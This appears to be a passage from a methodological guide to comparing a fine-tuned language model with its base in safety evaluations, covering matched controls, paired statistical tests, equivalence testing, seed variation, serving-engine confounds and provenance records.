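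Repeating a fine-tune from scratch with a new seed is like making an independent mouse line. It guards against a fault that affects only one run, such as a corrupted checkpoint or an unlucky order of examples, but not against a fault in the dataset, which every run repeats. The new Card19 lines were so informative partly because Bjanes and colleagues disabled the gene by a different method. A safety researcher could likewise have another model write new examples of the same behaviour, or train all the weights instead of a small added set. If the effect appears with both methods, it is less likely to come from an accidental feature of either one.

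Datasets have passengers too, such as the sentence about Alibaba Cloud in the forum experiment. It appeared wherever the conversations did, so running more seeds could not have separated their effects. Such a passenger is hard to notice, but a researcher who does can remove it by editing the data, which is far easier than waiting for two neighbouring genes to separate.

Restoring a gene has only a partial counterpart in AI models. Copying back all the original weights just recreates the original model, so it can't show which changes matter. Copying back one layer at a time can, and the Card19 study suggests restoring both the intended target and parts that nobody meant to alter. But a fine-tune's effect may depend on several layers at once, so restoring any one of them may do little.

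### Where the comparison breaks down

A knockout leaves almost all of the genome unchanged, while a fine-tune can shift every weight slightly. Genes that sit close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. Weights are not passed from parent to copy in stretches like this, so the distance between two weights in a file doesn't predict whether they will change together. Which changes occur together in a fine-tune depends on the data and the training method.

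Mouse studies and model comparisons also differ in what they count as a sample. A group of ten mice corresponds to ten separate fine-tunes, not ten answers from one checkpoint. By that standard, many model comparisons have a sample size of one in each group.

Access to a matched control is the hardest difference to overcome between mouse genetics and AI safety. MRC Harwell, a British mouse genetics centre, breeds its N-derived knockouts with genetically matched C57BL/6NTac mice and uses the same substrain for wild-type controls, according to Taconic Biosciences, which sells the mice. Any laboratory can order them. The parent checkpoint of a commercial model is rarely for sale, so an outsider who wants to know what the latest round of safety training changed usually has to compare the new release with the previous one, which may also differ in many other ways.

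## Run the comparison and report it

A mouse laboratory can order a matched control, but a safety researcher usually has to make one and then rule out every other difference. The order of the work matters, because a wrong baseline or a stray system prompt spoils every measurement that follows. Suppose a laboratory has fine-tuned an open model on customer-service conversations and suspects that this variant refuses fewer harmful requests than the base. It could proceed like this:

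1. Write down the claim, the prompts, the measure and the smallest difference that would matter, before seeing any scores. "This fine-tune lowers the refusal rate by at least 2 points" is a claim that a test can contradict. "The model became less safe" is not.
2. Verify both siblings. Hash the weight files, confirm that the variant started from the base under test, and compare the token numbers that each model receives.
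3. Run the base against itself. If the siblings will use different pipelines, send the base through both. If they will share one, send the base through it twice.
4. Test both siblings under both sets of conditions.
5. Repeat the fine-tune with several seeds, and make as many control copies from harmless data.
6. Grade every answer with the same grader, without telling it which sibling wrote the answer, and analyse the results prompt by prompt.

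The smallest difference that matters depends on how people will use the model. If a service receives 10,000 harmful requests a day, a fall of 2 percentage points in the refusal rate means the model answers 200 more of them each day, and the laboratory has to decide whether that is too many. Chishti and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of risk, because a good average can hide a failure in one area. They admit that they chose their thresholds by intuition, and most laboratories will have to do the same. Writing the thresholds down before running the comparison at least stops anyone from choosing them to suit the result.

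Every saved result needs a prompt identifier so that the researcher can match the model versions' answers to the same prompt. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept results for 5,000 test items but didn't link them across conditions, so it had to compare averages from three runs. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) found public leaderboard entries in which a model and its compressed copy had answered different questions.

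The full answers are worth saving too, because someone may need to grade them again. Singh changed only the rule that picks the final answer out of a model's text, and one model's maths score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### What the same model does twice

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,282 test questions, then ran it again with changes that in theory should make no difference.

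| Run | Score | Questions whose result changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original run, on vLLM with eight H100 GPUs | 42.43% | |
| The same command again | 42.45% | 1.31% |
| A different engine (transformers) | 42.51% | 2.76% |
| One GPU instead of eight | 42.45% | 2.40% |
| An older type of GPU (A100) | 42.58% | 2.73% |

None of these runs was significantly worse than the original. So a researcher who saw 2% of results change after a fine-tune would have little reason to attribute the change to the fine-tune. A 4-bit copy of the same model changed 12.63% of results and scored 1.73 points lower, which is well outside the variation among these runs.

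The second pipeline can also expose a fault in the first. A 4-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 17.70% on vLLM, compared with 57.15% for the original. When Kübler and colleagues spot-checked the copy on transformers, the drop was much smaller, and they suspect a bug in vLLM. A statistical test on the vLLM scores could not have pointed to a bug, because those scores really did drop by a large amount.

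If the base scores very differently in the two pipelines, the laboratory should find the cause before going further. Subtracting the gap from the final result works only if the pipeline affects the variant by the same amount. Pape and colleagues also recommend reporting the noise between repeated runs separately from the difference between engines.

### Count the disagreements

Suppose the laboratory tests both siblings on 500 harmful prompts with the same engine and gets these invented results:

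| | Variant refuses | Variant complies |
|---|---|---|
| Base refuses | 420 | 30 |
| Base complies | 12 | 38 |

The base refuses 450 prompts (90.0%) and the variant 432 (86.4%), a fall of 3.6 points. The siblings behave alike on 458 prompts, so the whole difference comes from the other 42. If fine-tuning had no overall effect, each of those 42 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, measures how far the split departs from that:

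(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324/42 = 7.7

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value of 7.7 or more about 0.5% of the time. The standard error of the difference is

√(30 + 12 − (30 − 12)²/500) / 500 = 1.29 percentage points

so the 95% interval is 3.6 ± 1.96 × 1.29, or about 1.1 to 6.1 points. This is good evidence that the variant refuses less often than the base. It doesn't establish the claim the laboratory wrote down, a fall of at least 2 points, because the interval starts at 1.1.

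Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of prompts would have hidden the effect, because the standard error would be 2.04 points and the interval, −0.4 to 7.6, would include zero. Matching the prompts only requires saving their identifiers.

Kübler and colleagues use a version of this test that checks only for losses. They report that it can detect a drop of 0.3 points, but the evidence for that figure is weaker than it sounds. They flag a model if any of three related tests gives a p-value below 0.05, which could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%. The drop they cite, 0.29 points in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, had a p-value of 0.025 on the most favourable test, or 0.075 after a standard correction for running three. A safety study that tests twenty categories of harm separately has the same problem on a larger scale, since on average one category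 will look significant by chance.

### No difference found is not evidence of sameness

Suppose the laboratory runs the base on a second engine. The base refuses 17 prompts only on the first engine and 8 only on the second, a gap of 1.8 points. McNemar's statistic is 81/25, or 3.2, which is not significant at the 5% level. This does not show that the engines are equivalent.

A test of ten prompts would find no significant difference between almost any two models, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that they are the same. To show that the true gap is smaller than some margin, the researcher has to assume it is at least that large and then reject that assumption. The usual method is TOST (two one-sided tests). With a margin of 2 points, one test checks whether the gap could be +2 points or more, and the other whether it could be −2 points or less, each at the 5% level. Both tests reject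 exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −2 and +2.

Here the standard error is 1.00 point, so the 90% interval is 1.8 ± 1.64, or about 0.2 to 3.4. Because it extends past 2, the equivalence test fails. The 90% interval excludes zero, but the 95% interval, −0.2 to 3.8, includes it. The result is inconclusive, since the laboratory has shown neither that the engines differ nor that they are equivalent to within 2 points.

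Singh examined 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original. At a 2-point margin, 69% of the comparisons for older community-made copies and 78% of those for newer copies from a single vendor supported neither conclusion. Singh also audited 16 published claims that compression had done no noticeable harm. None came with a numerical margin set in advance or with the individual results for the tasks behind the claim.

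The number of prompts an equivalence test needs depends on d, the share of prompts on which the two runs disagree, and on the margin m. For an 80% chance of success when there is no true gap,

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × d / m²

With d = 5% and m = 2 points, that is about 1,070 prompts. Singh's planning tables give 773 because they use 0.84 in place of 1.282. That value suits a test that can fail on only one side, but an equivalence test can fail on either, so 773 prompts would give about a 60% chance of success. The tables' counts need to rise by nearly 40%. If the true gap is 1.8 points, the laboratory would need about 77,000 prompts to show that it is below 2, and its time would be better spent checking the second engine's default settings.

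When nobody set a margin beforehand, researchers can report the smallest margin their data would pass, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. In the engine example, that margin is 3.4 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports similar figures but warns that they only rule out effects of that size or larger and don't show equivalence. The warning is right, because any study passes if the margin is wide enough.

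Two models can also behave differently when their totals are equal. In 145 of Singh's comparisons the two models had identical scores, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Two siblings could both refuse 90% of harmful requests even though one has started answering questions about weapons and refusing more requests for insults. A report should give the number of changes in each direction (30 and 12 in the example above) as well as the difference.

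### Fill all four cells

To finish the crossed design, the laboratory runs the variant on the second engine too. Suppose it refuses 83.4% of the prompts there:

| | Engine A | Engine B | Effect of engine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 90.0% | 88.2% | −1.8 points |
| Variant | 86.4% | 83.4% | −3.0 points |
| Effect of fine-tuning | −3.6 points | −4.8 points | −1.2 points |

The bottom-right cell is the difference in differences, which shows how much the effect of fine-tuning depends on the engine:

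(83.4 − 88.2) − (86.4 − 90.0) = −4.8 + 3.6 = −1.2

The uncertainty in the difference in differences is also calculated from individual prompts. The researcher scores a refusal as 1 and compliance as 0, then does the same subtraction for each prompt. If 33 of the 500 prompts give −1, 27 give +1 and the rest give zero, the average is −1.2 points and the 95% interval runs from −4.2 to 1.8. With an interval that wide, the engines may make no difference to the effect, or fine-tuning may do twice as much damage on engine B. A difference in differences combines the noise of four scores, so it takes more prompts to measure well. The laboratory should report the effect on each engine rather than claim that the engine doesn't matter.

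Percentage points can mislead when scores are near 100%, because there is little room for change. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, the difference in differences is 2.26 points, but both scores on claude.ai were above 99.5%. It helps to check the ratio between the two versions' harmful response rates too. Without a system prompt, the rate rose from 3.06% to 5.33%, an increase of 74%, while on claude.ai it rose from 0.46% to 0.47%. The system prompt and safeguards on claude.ai therefore seem to matter on either scale.

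For agents, the first condition to vary for each model version is the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed results on a programming benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

### More prompts do not replace more fine-tuning runs

The interval of 1.1 to 6.1 points describes two particular checkpoints. A claim about what this kind of fine-tuning does has to allow for the variant that another seed would have produced. If refusal rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of τ, and the laboratory averages R fine-tuned copies, the standard error becomes roughly

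√(τ²/R + s²)

where s is the error from using a limited set of prompts, 1.29 points in the example. More prompts shrink s but leave τ²/R as it was. With τ = 2 points and the same average fall of 3.6:

| Design | Answers from fine-tuned copies | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, 500 prompts | 500 | −1.1 to 8.3 points |
| One copy, 5,000 prompts | 5,000 | −0.4 to 7.6 points |
| Five copies, 500 prompts | 2,500 | 0.5 to 6.7 points |

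Only the test of five copies supports a claim about the fine-tuning recipe, and it uses half as many answers as the 5,000-prompt test. In practice the laboratory also has to estimate τ from its copies, which widens the interval further when there are only a few.

A paired test can show a significant difference between two runs of the same recipe. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared two seeds for each of two model designs. For one design, the seeds differed in prediction error by 0.013 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.021). The two checkpoints did differ, but only because of the seed.

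Quantization can also depend on a random seed. The methods GPTQ and AWQ both use a random sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Singh drew different samples from the same source, and in 5 of 8 pairings of model and test, this alone reversed which method scored higher.

### When money or access is short

The full design for this example needs ten fine-tunes, five on the real data and five on harmless data. With the base, that makes eleven models, each answering 500 prompts on two engines, for a total of 11,000 answers. A minimal version, with one variant and two runs of the base, needs 1,500 answers. A laboratory can defend the minimal version if it claims less from the results.

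| What the laboratory lacks | What it should still do | What the claim must leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Money for more than one fine-tune | Compare that copy with its exact parent, prompt by prompt | What the same recipe would do with another seed |
| A control trained on harmless data | Report the change from the parent | That the content of the data caused it |
| A second engine | Run the base twice and set every option explicitly | How the siblings compare on other engines or in other formats |
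| The weights | Alternate requests between the siblings and record dates | That the change lies in the weights rather than the service |
| The parent checkpoint | Compare the two releases under the same conditions | That any one training change is responsible |
| Enough prompts | Report the interval and the counts in both directions | That the siblings are equally safe |

Which step to cut when resources are limited depends on the claim. If the claim is about a training method, extra seeds are worth more than a second engine. If it is about one released checkpoint that people will run in many ways, testing other engines and precisions comes first, because training with new seeds would only produce models that nobody will use. Writing down the claim, hashing the files and comparing token numbers take so little time and compute that there is no good reason to skip them.

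Testers can run fewer prompts by dropping those whose results don't change under random noise. Kübler and colleagues ran a base model ten times with some randomness on a test of 12,032 questions, and nearly half of the questions never changed result. The remaining questions still caught 86% of the changes in one compressed copy and 89% in another. The method suits tests of engines and compression, but it is riskier for a fine-tune, which can change refusals that random noise doesn't. The refusal rate on the remaining prompts is also no longer the true rate.

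Comparing output texts is quick because it needs no grader, and it can also show where careful testing is most needed. Across 15 models, *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* found that models whose text changed more under batching also tended to have more changes in safety results (correlation 0.91). Part of that correlation is automatic, because a refusal can't become compliance unless the text changes.

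### A one-page provenance record

The laboratory should fill in one record for each model version and compare the two line by line. It should fix, test or disclose any difference other than the intervention.

| Entry | What to write | A fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Repository, commit, file name and hash | The mislabelled small Pythia models |
| Parent | The same details for the starting checkpoint | A fine-tune of the base version compared with the instruction-tuned version |
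| Training data | Version, hash, source, and the model that wrote any of it | The dataset missing from early Claude Opus 4 snapshots |
| Seeds | For generating data, training, quantizing and sampling | A result that depends on one lucky run |
| Tokenizer and template | Hashes, and the saved token numbers for every prompt | Qwen's default identity sentence |
| Engine | Name, version and all options, including defaults | Ollama's repetition penalty |
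| Precision | Number format or quantization method | A 4-bit copy that has lost half its refusals |
| Decoding | Temperature, length limit, stopping rules and number of tries | Cut-off answers that count as failures |
| Grader | Model or rule, version and full instructions | Refusals missed because of a curly apostrophe |
| Dates | Download, first request and last request | A product update halfway through the study |

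For a hosted model, Pape and colleagues would also report the provider and any version fingerprint the service returns. If a router sends requests to several providers, they would report which provider and model handled each request, and whether retries or substitutes were allowed.

The record should give the settings that took effect, which may differ from those the researcher requested. For example, according to Inspect's *Model Providers*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation software no longer passes a temperature setting to Anthropic's API, because the API now rejects it. A script that sets the temperature to 0 still runs, with a warning in the log. Researchers can also set Inspect to retry a request on another Claude model when the first model's classifiers decline it. In a refusal test, this option would replace the first model's refusals with another model's answers.

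Default settings can also differ between related models. By default, Inspect sends requests for GPT-4 models through OpenAI's older interface and requests for GPT-5 and later models through a newer one. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on a programming benchmark from the newer interface, and the developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between two interfaces to its own model. Epoch AI also found default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 among four public versions of the GPQA science test, so naming the benchmark isn't enough to specify the decoding settings.

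### What existing forms leave out

Several standard forms already hold parts of this record. A model card describes a model and its intended use, usually in prose. A bill of materials for AI is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, based on the parts lists that companies keep for software. The two main formats for it are CycloneDX and SPDX. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines version 1.7 of CycloneDX, and *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes the addition of 36 fields to SPDX for datasets, models and their provenance. Evaluation logs record a test rather than a model.

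| Form | What it covers | What it leaves out or optional |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Purpose, training data in outline, test results, limitations | Exact files, and the conditions of each test |
| CycloneDX | Parts, parent models, datasets, an embedded model card | How someone ran a particular comparison |
| SPDX 3.0 | Datasets, models and their provenance | The same |
| Inspect log | Task, model name, settings, and every prompt, answer and score | Where the weights came from and what they were trained on |
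| Every Eval Ever | Who ran the test, engine or platform, settings, meaning of the score | The model's training history, and any detail the source didn't report |

CycloneDX comes closest to covering a model's ancestry. The sample record in its *AI models and model cards* lists a speech model's ancestor by name and version, with links to the ancestor's own records. Inspect covers the test itself best. It writes a log for every task by default, according to its *Log Files* page. A paired test needs the input, output and score for each prompt, and *Eval Logs* lists all three among the log's contents. *Log Viewer* adds the version of the test code.

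*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared format for results from many sources, with a public database. Most fields are optional so that the database can include older results, but this means 98% of its entries omit the platform that ran the model or mark it as unknown. The format still helped the researchers find faults. When they reran three models on 14 benchmarks, they discovered that a Pythia model's official answers on one benchmark were blank and had scored zero. But they note that the format can't always reveal the cause of a discrepancy if the serving details are missing.

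No form in the table covers both the model's history and the test. A laboratory can connect two of them, the evaluation log and the bill of materials, by recording the hash of the weights in both. Anyone who has the log can then find the right ancestry record, even if the model's name has changed.

### Cost, secrecy and empty forms

Careful comparisons take more work and money, so there will be fewer of them. Epoch AI says that getting an open model to run correctly through outside providers is laborious and expensive, and is one of the main reasons its evaluations take so long. But much of the current spending goes on repeating work that nobody recorded well enough to reuse. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning just the tests in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If a team publishes its individual results, the next team can run a paired test against the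 same baseline and pay only to test the new model, provided it can reproduce the conditions.

Companies also have reasons to keep their data and methods secret, but they can publish most of the record without exposing either. A hash of a weight file reveals nothing useful about the weights, and neither does a statement that two siblings share a parent and differ in one dataset. A dataset's hash is riskier, because anyone who already has a copy of the dataset can confirm that the company used it, which the company may want to hide. The company could show the full record to an outside auditor and publish only the list of differences.

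Cryptography can replace some of the trust that this requires. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes systems that sign a record during training or use secure hardware to prove facts about a model. These systems are promising but incomplete. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that a hash can't prove that a checkpoint came from the training procedure someone describes, because nobody can repeat the training exactly. It also argues that existing frameworks for signed records can't represent a model with several parents. If a company discloses nothing, readers should treat the comparison as the company's own statement about its product.

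The most serious worry is that people will fill in the form and nobody will check it. Erfan and colleagues used an automatic tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 popular models on Hugging Face. Every bill had all the required fields, which the tool can fill by itself. On average, only 19.5% of the model-card section was complete. Nearly every record had something in the description field, but only 211 had a meaningful description. The study measured only whether the fields were filled, so the share with correct information could be lower. Cell biologists had a similar experience with authentication rules that nobody enforced.

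It helps to let software write the entries. The program that loads a file can compute its hash, and the engine can save the token numbers and the settings it applied, so nobody has to type them from memory. Someone else should then check a sample. If two of the ten entries in a record are wrong, checking five at random will find at least one of the errors 78% of the time. Rerunning twenty prompts on the stated setup also takes little work and can catch mistakes in entries that look complete.

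### Questions to ask of a published comparison

- Which files produced each score, and does the paper give a commit or a hash for them?
- Did the variant start from the exact checkpoint that serves as the baseline?
- What else changed in training, such as the amount of data, the number of steps or the model that wrote the examples?
- Did both siblings receive the same tokens, including any default system prompt?
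- Did they run on the same engine, at the same precision, with the same settings in effect?
- What happened when the researchers ran the base against itself?
- How many separate fine-tuning runs are behind the result, as opposed to how many prompts?
- On how many prompts did each sibling refuse when the other complied?
- If the paper reports no difference, what margin did the researchers choose, and did they choose it before they saw the scores?
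- Did the same version of the same grader score all the answers?
- Does the abstract claim anything about models, formats or services that the researchers didn't test?
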